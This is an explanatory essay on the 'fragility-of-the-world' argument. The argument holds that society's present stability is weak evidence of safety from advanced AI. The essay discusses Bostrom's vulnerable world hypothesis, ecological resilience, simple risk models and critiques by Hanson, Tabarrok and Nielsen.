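# The fragility-of-the-world argument: what society's stability implies about the danger of advanced AI

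## The argument and the meaning of stability, resilience and fragility

The fragility-of-the-world argument is about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, meaning AI systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work. It focuses more on society than on the technology. The argument is that societies are stable only under certain conditions and that advanced AI could remove some of them, so present stability is weak evidence that the technology will do little harm.

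The argument has no single author. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the possibility that some future invention will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance become far stronger. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), the risk researcher David Manheim added the danger that builds up as technologies come to depend on one another. Much of the vocabulary comes from ecology, especially C. S. Holling's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), which describes how lakes, fisheries and animal populations can absorb great disturbances and then suddenly change.

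### The premises

In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Society is stable under present conditions.
2. That stability rests on identifiable conditions: mass destruction is difficult; few of the people who could cause it want to; critical systems have spare capacity; dangerous change comes slowly enough for people to answer it; and holding power requires the cooperation of many people.
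3. Advanced AI could weaken several of these conditions at once.
4. No substitute for them is ready.
5. Therefore present calm overstates how safe society is from advanced AI.

The conclusion concerns what society's survival so far tells us about the danger of advanced AI, so someone can accept it while thinking catastrophe unlikely. It challenges the common inference that, because civilisation has survived generations of dangerous technology, it will probably survive the next one too. If a footbridge has carried walkers for fifty years, that gives an engineer little evidence about whether it can carry lorries. Premises 2 and 3 together amount to the claim that advanced AI is to society what a lorry is to the footbridge. Bostrom similarly regards the truth of his own hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

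The conditions in premise 2 differ in kind. Mass destruction is difficult partly because of physics. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard and expensive to produce. Spare capacity, such as empty hospital beds or grain in a warehouse, exists because somebody pays for it. A ruler who needs soldiers, clerks and tax collectors has to keep enough of them willing to serve. Nobody designed these conditions as a system, yet they compensate for one another. A society can live with a few people who would like to kill millions while the means are scarce, and it can live with the spread of a dangerous technique while the spread is slow and defences catch up. The words "at once" in premise 3 are important because the remaining conditions may compensate for the loss of one, but may not be able to if three fail together.

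*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* describes one way AI might make society less stable. AI would speed up the development of other harmful technologies and widen access to them, which would affect both the difficulty of destruction and the pace of change. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a slower route, in which many locally significant disruptions accumulate and wear down political institutions, markets and social trust, until a modest disturbance sets off a cascade, a failure that spreads from one system to others that depend on it.

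The evidence so far is partial. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also says that attackers are using AI tools in real cyber operations. Failing to rule out help does not show that such weapons have become easy to make. But premise 3 is only a claim about what could happen, which makes it easy to accept and also limits how much it can support.

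Premise 4 currently rests on a lack of evidence that substitutes exist, which is weaker support than evidence that they do not. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most initiatives to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write some practices into law. Laws about AI are only one possible substitute, and a society might also become better able to withstand shocks. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed a way to measure that ability and tried it on Australia with public data. They could identify gaps, for instance in stockpiles for health emergencies, but they could not say whether Australia's resilience was adequate, because they had no agreed level of sufficient resilience and no comparable scores for other countries.

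A related argument starts from the size of AI's effects. According to the numbered argument in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021), advanced AI is likely to have a large impact relative to other developments, and is more likely than they are to affect humanity's long-term course. The fragility argument does not require a very large impact, because a modest change of an unfamiliar kind is enough if a society is close to the limit of what it can absorb.

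### Stability and resilience

Stability is a society's tendency to stay near its present way of working under the disturbances it normally meets. Resilience is its ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to a shock, including one it has never met before. It is easy to have one without the other. A household with a steady salary and no savings is very stable because its finances barely change from month to month, but it cannot pay the rent if the salary stops. A freelance musician with an erratic income, a year's savings and a second trade has much less stable finances but would get through a similar loss of income.

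Holling distinguished between constancy and persistence in ecosystems. An engineer who builds a device for a narrow range of predictable conditions cares about constancy, which is how little the device strays from its target and how quickly it returns. Holling argued that for a system that keeps meeting the unexpected, constancy matters less than persistence, which is whether the system continues to exist. He plotted the numbers of a predator and its prey as a point moving on a plane. From anywhere inside a region he called the domain of attraction, the two populations return to the same balance. From outside that region, they move away from the balance and one of them dies out.

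One of his cases is a small crater lake in Italy. Until Roman times the lake's biological productivity stayed at the same low level, even as the land around it turned from steppe to grassland and then to forest. About 171 BC the Romans built a road, the Via Cassia, which subtly altered the flow of water, and the lake rapidly became rich in nutrients. An observer in 200 BC would have had many centuries of sound evidence that the lake was hard to disturb, but none of it would have covered the effects of building a road. Unlike a lake, a society has members who can sometimes foresee a disturbance and prevent it, so the case suggests what could happen to a society but doesn't predict that it will.

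In a later essay, *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), Holling gave the two properties separate names. Engineering resilience is resistance to disturbance and speed of return to balance. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before it begins to work in a different way. Body temperature shows the difference. Warm-blooded animals hold their internal temperature within a narrow band, but they also tolerate less departure from it. Holling's figures put the range of internal temperatures that animals can survive at about 20 degrees Celsius for warm-blooded animals, 30 for cold-blooded animals in water, and 40 for cold-blooded land animals. Birds and mammals have flourished all the same, which suggests that a loss of tolerance is not always a step towards ruin.

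If a system has only one state in which it can settle, Holling pointed out, the only resilience to measure is the near-equilibrium kind, such as how long the system takes to return to that state. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, apply the idea of multiple stable states to human society and its economy as a whole, which they picture as a ball in a valley. Small shocks push the ball up the slope and it rolls back. A large enough shock pushes it over the ridge, and processes inside the system then carry it down into another valley, possibly a much worse one. They call this picture "vastly oversimplified". Whether there is another valley nearby is a crux between people who find the fragility argument persuasive and people who do not.

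Gandhi and colleagues note that different writers treat resilience as an attribute, a process or an outcome. They distinguish coping capacity, the resources for responding immediately after a shock, from adaptive capacity, the policies that adjust a society to danger over the longer term. The two can conflict, because coping preserves existing arrangements and adaptation may require people to give them up.

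### Fragility in numbers

A society is fragile if the harm it suffers grows faster than the size of the shock. Car crashes are a familiar example of this kind of growth, because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour has four times the energy it has at 50. Suppose a society responds in the same way, so that a shock of size *x* does *x*² units of harm. Two separate shocks of size 5 then do 25 + 25 = 50 units of harm, while a single shock of size 10 does 100, twice the harm for the same total shock.

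The extra 50 units arise because the shocks strike together. Simultaneous shocks of size *x* and *y* cause harm of (*x* + *y*)² = *x*² + *y*² + 2*xy*. If they had struck apart, the total would not include the last term, which here is 2 × 5 × 5 = 50. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe the same effect, in which hazards that occur together can cause more damage than they would have caused separately.

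Uneven shocks do more harm for the same reason. Shocks that are always of size 5 do 25 units of harm each, while shocks that alternate between 0 and 10 have the same average size but do 50 units on average. (Under the square rule, average harm equals the square of the average shock plus the variance, a measure of how widely the shocks spread.) A technology could thus make a fragile society worse off without increasing the average size of shocks. Past experience also leads people to underestimate large shocks. Someone who has seen no shock above size 5 has seen at most 5 units of harm for each unit of shock, and will expect a shock of size 10 to do 50 units, half the true figure.

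Treating harm as the square of the shock is an illustration, and real societies may not follow that rule. In some systems, each additional unit of shock does less harm than the one before. If harm were the square root of the shock, two shocks of size 5 would together do about 4.5 units of harm, while one of size 10 would do only about 3.2. Harm also can't accelerate forever, because it can't exceed the loss of everything.

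### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Vulnerability is a weakness through which a given hazard would do serious harm. It is always vulnerability to something: thatch is a poor roof in a fire and a fairly good one in an earthquake. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, take over a formula from disaster research:

Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is the source of danger, and exposure is where a hazard and a vulnerability meet. Liu and colleagues write that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die." For example, an earthquake is a hazard, buildings that cannot withstand it are a vulnerability, and their location in an earthquake zone is the exposure.

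Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the risk. If criminals attack hospitals with malicious software written by AI, the attack is the hazard, the number of hospitals whose computers they can reach is the exposure, and the vulnerability is whatever makes the wards stop when the computers do, such as a lack of paper records. Hospital managers can lower the risk without changing the AI. Nobody has units for these quantities at the scale of a civilisation, so there the formula is a reminder of where to look, not a way to calculate the risk. The terms are also harder to separate at that scale. In an example from Arnscheidt and colleagues, air travel is a vulnerability that turns local exposure to a disease into global exposure.

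Liu and colleagues think that research on human extinction has focused too much on hazards, and the fragility argument can help correct this. But they allow that some hazards would be so large that vulnerability and exposure would hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made this region of space uninhabitable. If some AI danger is of that kind, society's fragility has almost no bearing on it.

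### Devastation, collapse and extinction

Writers on these subjects have different disasters in mind. Bostrom sets his threshold at civilisational devastation, which is any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP lasting over a decade. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the death of 10 per cent of the population as a rough anchor for a global catastrophe. They define global collapse as a rapid movement towards a state in which the global system no longer provides for the material subsistence of most people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, as under a world tyranny that never ended.

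These outcomes do not fall on a single scale of severity. World output could fall by half for twelve years without most people losing their subsistence, which would be devastation without collapse, and a permanent tyranny might kill rather few people. Much also depends on recovery, and Arnscheidt and colleagues consider it unclear whether humanity could recover from a global collapse. Bostrom deliberately set his threshold below extinction because he wanted to know what could justify drastic measures such as much wider surveillance, and a catastrophe well short of extinction would be enough. An argument that succeeds at his threshold may still fail to establish a risk of extinction. Fragility can explain how a shock grows into a general breakdown, but a case for extinction also has to explain why the survivors would die.

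### Three versions of the argument

Writers who think society is fragile have different reasons, which call for different evidence. In the version closest to Bostrom's, stability depends on outside conditions, chiefly the difficulty of mass destruction. A society may be sturdy by any ordinary measure, but an invention can change those conditions so that its sturdiness is no longer enough. Past stability is then good evidence about how society fares while the conditions hold, but very little evidence about what happens once they are gone.

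In Manheim's version of the argument, the danger comes from interdependence and need not involve any single invention. He hypothesizes that continued technological development raises systemic fragility until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them all together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Someone counting fallen ladders would see steady improvement until then. Manheim observes that preventive policing, one of Bostrom's remedies, does not reduce the risk from systemic fragility.

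In another version of the argument, calm itself causes the fragility. Holling describes grasslands in east and south Africa where wild herds grazed intensely in bursts. This preserved both deep-rooted grasses that withstand drought and more productive grasses that do not. When ranchers switched to moderate, constant grazing, the land yielded more in the short term, but the drought-resistant grasses declined. Woody shrubs could then take over after a drought that the grassland could once have survived. Manheim suggests that something similar happens in technology, where the rarer failures are, the more complexity engineers can build up before one occurs.

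This last version supports a stronger conclusion than the others. If calm causes fragility, a long calm is to some degree evidence of danger, whereas it is only weak evidence of safety if stability depends on outside conditions. A claim this strong needs more support than an analogy with pasture, where the mechanism is competition between two kinds of grass and has no obvious counterpart in a society.

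### Which premise each objection concerns

A pessimist can also deny premise 1, that society is stable. Bostrom attributes the absence so far of a civilisation-destroying invention to luck rather than careful policy. If he is right, society's apparent stability may only be luck, and rejecting the premise gives us no reason to feel safer.

The most serious objection to premise 2 is that societies may owe their stability to a general ability to improvise, repair and cooperate, and not to a short list of conditions. AI could then weaken every condition on the list and people would still recover. Against this, Liu and colleagues cite historical studies in which even small outside shocks destabilised vulnerable societies, but these studies don't show how many societies are vulnerable. A related objection to the interdependence version is that connections between regions carry relief as well as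 failure. Arnscheidt and colleagues grant that such connections make a system less susceptible to small shocks.

A critic of premise 3 can reply that AI also strengthens some of the conditions. A system that finds software flaws for an attacker can find them for the defender too, and Gandhi and colleagues expect advanced AI to offer safeguards against some of the threats it contributes to. The disagreement is then about which effect is larger and which comes first. On premise 4, a substitute need not be ready today if people can build it in time. Manheim accepts that enough resilient new technology would reverse the trend he fears.

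One can also accept all four premises and resist the conclusion. Gunpowder, electricity and nuclear fission each changed the conditions of social life, and civilisation survived them. That record is evidence about how societies cope when conditions change, not just about one set of conditions. The usual reply is that nobody would be alive to compile the record if things had gone otherwise. This weakens the record as evidence about the risk of extinction, but much less as evidence about the risk of devastation, which would have left many people alive to record it.

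## Stability that depends on mass destruction being difficult

Bostrom thinks stability depends chiefly on mass destruction staying difficult. He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls so far, mostly white and none black, and they cannot put any back because they cannot un-invent a technology.

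His main illustration, "easy nukes", begins on 12 September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs turned out to need rare and expensive material. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough.

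Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. Suppose the American government had then banned nuclear physics. Dismissed physicists would have speculated about the reason, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. After losing a few cities, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, give up electricity and live under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody left can assemble a bomb, and the danger returns as soon as the survivors' descendants relearn how to make glass and generate electricity.

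This story is not evidence that such a technology exists. But nobody in 1933 could have known whether physics would make mass destruction easy, and the institutions of the time would have been no stronger if it had.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition", continued technological development will at some point bring capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely. The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

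1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

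His threshold for devastation far exceeds anything in modern history. A death toll of 15 per cent of the world's population is more than double the combined share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression, compared with the 50 per cent he requires.

The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed, because civilisation might leave the semi-anarchic condition in time. It also includes no prediction of when the danger would arise. A vulnerability can appear when people discover a dangerous technique and disappear when they find an affordable defence. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and offers it mainly as a way to see what would follow if it were.

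### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause devastation. Ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen in a year that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably collapse within a few years.

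In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have an incentive to do enormous harm, even if none of them has apocalyptic motives. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, both superpowers kept nuclear missiles on submarines, which strategists believed an attacker could not find and destroy in time, so neither side could expect to escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have survived fairly well, and each would have known that the other had the same reason to strike. Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligent AI as a possible real case, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

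In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little damage. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving and heating might have warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius. Typical forecasts for this century are between 3 and 4.5 degrees. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent of yearly income might be enough to tempt half the world's population into an action that devastates civilisation if that many people take it.

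Type-0 vulnerabilities are accidents. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. Bostrom remarks that we were lucky the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first. His purer example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment that everyone has good reason to think safe converts the planet into an exotic form of matter.

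Only Type-1 depends directly on how many people can cause mass destruction. In the other types, destruction may be as difficult as before, but people have a reason to cause it or don't know that they are causing it.

### Four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world

One of the four remedies Bostrom considers is restricting technological development. Stopping it altogether would mean ending inventive work almost everywhere, which he would consider an existential catastrophe in itself. He is more hopeful about slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development.

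A second remedy is to change people's motives. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker, ten, or ten thousand to devastate civilisation. Halving the residual helps only if the number required lies between the residual's old and new sizes. If the possibilities span five powers of ten, each equally likely, the chance of that is about 6 per cent.

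Bostrom therefore turns to preventive policing strong enough to stop anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings in real time, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Policing would do little about states, so the remaining remedy is global governance that can hold even powerful states to an agreement. Bostrom notes that decades of effort had achieved only limited nuclear disarmament, although all sides accepted that the threat was real.

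Both would take years to build, and a vulnerability might emerge with only days of warning. Bostrom thinks this is a reason to build some of the capacity in advance. He also accepts that such a system could entrench a tyranny, and he does not claim that its benefits outweigh that danger. He thinks the strength of the case for it is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis.

### How risk grows with the number of people

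Suppose that *N* people can each devastate civilisation, and that each has a yearly chance *p* of doing so. The chance that any one of them refrains for a year is 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* at one in a million:

| People able to cause devastation | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
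|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | practically certain |

So a society can go from fairly safe to almost certain to be destroyed without anyone becoming more malicious. But if *p* falls to one in a billion, the yearly risk with ten million people drops back to 1 per cent.

These figures also qualify Bostrom's pessimism about changing motives. With 10,000 capable people, halving *p* halves the yearly risk, from 1 per cent to 0.5. With ten million, halving *p* still leaves the risk above 99 per cent. Better motives, or better screening of people in sensitive laboratories, are therefore most useful while few people have the capability. Bostrom makes a similar point about the first years after a dangerous discovery, when using it may still require special equipment and training.

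The assumption of independence is doubtful. If instead everyone attacked or no one did in any given year, each person's chance of attacking would still be one in a million, but the risk to civilisation would also be one in a million, however large *N* is. Real people are somewhere between these extremes. Those who share a grievance or are responding to the same war will tend to attack in the same years, which leaves more years with no attack. If one attacker is enough to devastate the world, the formula probably exaggerates the risk.

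With easy nukes the error can be in the opposite direction, because each bomb destroys one city and devastation takes hundreds of bombs. If ten million people decide independently, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a bomb in a given year, the average is ten bombs a year, and a year with 200 is practically impossible. But if one attack inspires others, there might be many years without an attack and then a year with hundreds. Bostrom expects some imitation, because after the first attack everybody would know that it was possible.

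*p* is also unlikely to stay constant. After a failed attempt, governments would guard materials more closely and watch the people who know how to use them. Years of scientific training may weed out some unstable people, though someone intent on destruction may also enrol to learn how to cause it.

### Sotos's model of how long civilisations last

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same calculation to estimate how long a civilisation survives. He writes *E* for the number of people, groups or states with the means to end civilisation, and *P* for the yearly chance that each of them triggers it. The chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and setting this equal to one half gives a median survival time of about

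0.7 / (*E* × *P*)

For 10,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance each, the median is 70 years. If *E* grows by 1 per cent a year, a median that would be 600 years with *E* constant falls below 200.

Sotos puts *E* at about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how far biotechnology might raise it, he searched PubMed, a biomedical database, for papers on "genetic techniques" published between 2008 and 2015. He found more than 1.5 million author names, and about 180,000 of them appeared on five or more papers. If new techniques raised *E* to 10,000 and *P* were one in ten million, civilisation would have a 1 per cent chance of ending within about ten years. He also imagines a million hospital workers who engineer viruses every working day. Keeping the risk to 1 per cent over a decade would then require a *P* below one in a billion, which he suspects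 human nature may rule out.

Sotos's estimate for humanity of "decades to centuries" is only as reliable as these inputs. Publishing genetics papers does not mean that someone can build a weapon, and Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people engineer organisms today. He has no data for *P*. He also assumes that the weapon never fails and that the first use ends civilisation. Defences enter the model only by reducing *E*, since an effective vaccine leaves fewer people able to succeed. He argues that defences could lag for a long time because each new kind of attack may need its own remedy, which people would have to develop, manufacture in perhaps billions of doses and distribute before the disease took hold.

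He also claims that any spread of *P* around its average would make survival less likely. This is true if *P* differs between people, because one person who is certain to attack is enough, but it is false if everyone has the same unknown *P*. Suppose that *P* is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, and that there are ten million people. There is an even chance that nobody would ever attack, so the risk of disaster within a year is about 50 per cent, whereas using the average *P* of one in a million would make disaster look almost certain. The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on whether one can rule out the possibility that hardly anyone would use such a weapon.

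The choice of end-point also matters. Sotos builds on a 2013 model by J. Cooper, in which each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Cooper counted only extinction, and found that humanity lasted 8,000 years on average. But the assumed attack rate implies about a thousand releases a year at the start, so the population would collapse almost at once, and most of the 8,000 years would pass with too few people left for attacks to be common. By Bostrom's threshold, civilisation would have been devastated in the first few days.

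Sotos suggests that such risks could explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. After about 80 times the median survival time, only one civilisation in 10²⁴ would remain. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) reverses the inference, concluding from the lack of contact that technological civilisations typically last no more than about 5,000 years, on optimistic assumptions about how readily intelligent life arises. If intelligent life is rare, they could last much longer without our having heard from them. Even if they typically last only a short time, we could not infer from that what ended them.

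### Why sabotage is rare

Bostrom argues that a few people do want to destroy civilisation, in response to the obvious objection to these calculations that almost nobody does. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them if they had obtained them. He also points to hackers who have disabled city services for ransom, and to others who seem to have acted out of ideology or curiosity. He grants that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

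Sabotage is rare, which is hard to explain if society is fragile. Railway lines, power lines and pipelines run for thousands of miles without guards. Millions of people could damage them with ordinary tools, yet very few try, and those who do rarely cause lasting disruption.

If few people cause mass destruction because few want to, *p* is low and society can tolerate a large *N*. But the people who want to cause great harm may mostly be bad at planning it. In that case, a technology that did the planning for them could sharply increase the danger, so it matters how much AI helps attackers. Sabotage may also achieve little because engineers soon repair the damage. That would be evidence of real resilience, but only against damage that engineers can repair. Attackers may also want money, attention or political concessions, which they couldn't get from a ruined society. That would protect us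 from most criminals and terrorists, but not from the apocalyptic residual.

It is hard to tell from the rarity of sabotage alone which of these explanations is right, and probably all of them are partly true. The rarity does set a ceiling on *p*. Suppose that ten million people could carry out a certain attack and that nobody has done so in ten years, or 100 million person-years. By the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, we can then be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance per person is below three in 100 million. If *p* were at that ceiling and the same ten million people could devastate civilisation, the yearly risk would still be about 26 per cent. The true figure could be far lower, and most people who would cut a cable would not kill millions, but a decade without sabotage does not show that the risk is low enough.

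The scarcity of malice protects only against Type-1 vulnerabilities. It doesn't stop a frightened government from striking first, or millions of people from collectively causing harm by heating their homes.

### Hanson's doubts about the trend and the remedy

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) questions the common belief that technology is making it easier for small groups to do great damage. People say this of guns, bombs, germs, planes and computer hacking, but he had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person acting alone could kill no more people than someone could have 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do. Sandberg looked at a standard index of the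 lethality of weapons, which rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

One of Hanson's readers objected, correctly, that a thief does not have to pay to build a weapon. But theft has not been easy either, since as far as anyone knows only states have ever possessed nuclear weapons. A better reply is that Bostrom's hypothesis does not require a trend. In the easy-nukes story, the damage done by individuals would have stayed flat until the first city was destroyed. And if Kelly is right, past centuries are no evidence of how a society copes when individuals can kill millions, because no society has had to. Hanson's point does count heavily against the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable. Anyone who makes that claim needs to show it for a particular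 technology.

Hanson also has doubts about the remedy. Lawyers warn that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that extreme cases are a poor guide to what the rules should be, and he suspects the same is true of unlikely disasters. For every extreme scenario that calls for more governance, someone can construct another in which governance causes the disaster, and the two are very hard to compare. Bostrom wrote that he would say almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance and global governance because they were already well known. Hanson answers that anyone who looks for new benefits in the far future should also look for new dangers there. He adds that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites policymakers' reaction to speculation about nanotechnology as an example.

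Even if all of this is right, the vulnerable world hypothesis could still be true, and we would then have no good remedy.

### Tabarrok's defence of open societies

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that fast and free technological progress may be safer than control even if the urn contains black balls. He assumes that dangerous inventions have antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could each defeat an engineered disease without any surveillance. If every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, the danger comes from drawing a black ball before its antidote. Drawing many balls at once helps because the two may come out together, and drawing quickly shortens the wait for the antidote if they don't.

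Drawing many balls at once makes people slightly safer. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains one black ball and one antidote, and people are safe if the antidote comes out before the black ball or together with it. If they draw one ball at a time, their chance of being safe is 50 per cent. If they draw two at a time, it rises to 50.5 per cent, and if they draw ten at a time, to about 54.5 per cent.

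A reader who replied to *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the more basic difficulty that an antidote must be deployed as well as discovered. A weapon may need to work only once and in one place, while a vaccine has to reach almost everyone. The reader granted that far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, which would help the defence. Tabarrok answered that an antidote, properly defined, is a technology powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger when both appear together. This definition saves his premise but makes it much less obvious that every black ball has an antidote. Faster research would also do little to speed up factories, clinical trials and legislatures.

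Tabarrok also estimates how rare black balls must be. He guesses that people have made some 500 million inventions and discoveries, counting ideas and institutions as well as machines. For a record without disaster to be more likely than not, each batch of 100,000 must have had at least about a 99.97 per cent chance of being harmless. He assumes that the danger per invention has not risen, which he admits is suspect. Even if it has not, the total risk each year grows as people invent more. If people make three billion inventions a year by 2200, he calculates, and each batch is 99.993 per cent safe, the chance of getting through a single year without disaster is about 12 per cent.

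Tabarrok's strongest argument is that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. States caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. A world state would have to crush dissent to keep its power, and it would have strong reasons to hold back inventions that might strengthen its subjects. It would also want weapons that nobody else had, so it might search for the civilisation-destroying technologies that Bostrom calls black balls. Tabarrok sees no reason to expect it to use its powers to protect humanity, since present governments often subsidise harmful activities to benefit small interest groups.

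States have done the most killing partly because they have had armies and police, and nobody knows what individuals would do with comparable power. Still, this record is hard to rebut as an argument against trusting one institution with everything. Readers on the forum replied that Bostrom analyses the surveillance state more than he recommends it. Both sides are partly right, since he does write in his summary for policymakers that a general defence against easy mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

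Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, looks for a way between these positions. He asks whether people could design a "provably beneficial" surveillance system, with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats and leave ordinary liberties at least as secure as they are now. He finds it hopeful that most existing systems have little outside oversight, because this means designers have hardly begun to try. But he offers no design, and he leaves open Tabarrok's question about who would keep the guarantees in force.

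### Recipes for ruin and the Friendly World Hypothesis

Nielsen thinks much of the disagreement is about whether "recipes for ruin" are possible: simple, easily executed and almost ungovernable instructions that could end humanity or do catastrophic damage. Someone who thinks science will never discover such a recipe has little reason to accept Bostrom's remedies. Nielsen complains that many technology enthusiasts assume it never will, without argument.

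Nielsen calls their position the Friendly World Hypothesis. He formulates it roughly as the claim that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. He deliberately does not make it the exact denial of Bostrom's hypothesis, and regards the two as ends of a continuum. Both could be true. For example, a technology that was almost certain to kill 15 per cent of humanity and spare the rest would make Bostrom's hypothesis true, but Nielsen's could still hold.

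To show how a danger could stay hidden, Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants had learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could set the planet's surface alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example does not depend on the details. Only ignorance would protect this civilisation, and its own science would be removing that protection.

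Nielsen disputes the argument that an easy recipe for ruin would already have happened by chance. He replies that chance explores only a tiny fraction of the ways matter can be arranged, while someone who understands the science can search for the dangerous ones directly. He also observes that the energy of a one-kiloton nuclear explosion would cost only about 50,000 dollars at wholesale electricity prices. The first bombs were expensive for other reasons, and no general law requires every weapon that powerful to be expensive.

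Whether a recipe exists depends on more than the laws of physics. How dangerous a pathogen is depends on its hosts' immune systems, and fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes. The colour of a ball can therefore change after people have drawn it. This supports Tabarrok's view, and it means that defenders may be able to reduce the danger even if Bostrom's hypothesis is true.

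Nobody can make a complete map of possible technologies, though one would help in judging drastic remedies. Nielsen points out that the hypothesis covers all possible future technologies, far more than anyone could explore, and he doubts that it is testable in the usual sense. Finding a recipe for ruin would refute the idea of a friendly world, but no number of harmless inventions would prove it. Tabarrok suggests that a good theory might settle the question without a map. It might show, for instance, that any technology cheap and powerful enough to destroy civilisation is also cheap and powerful enough to make it far more resilient. As he says, nobody has confirmed such a theory.

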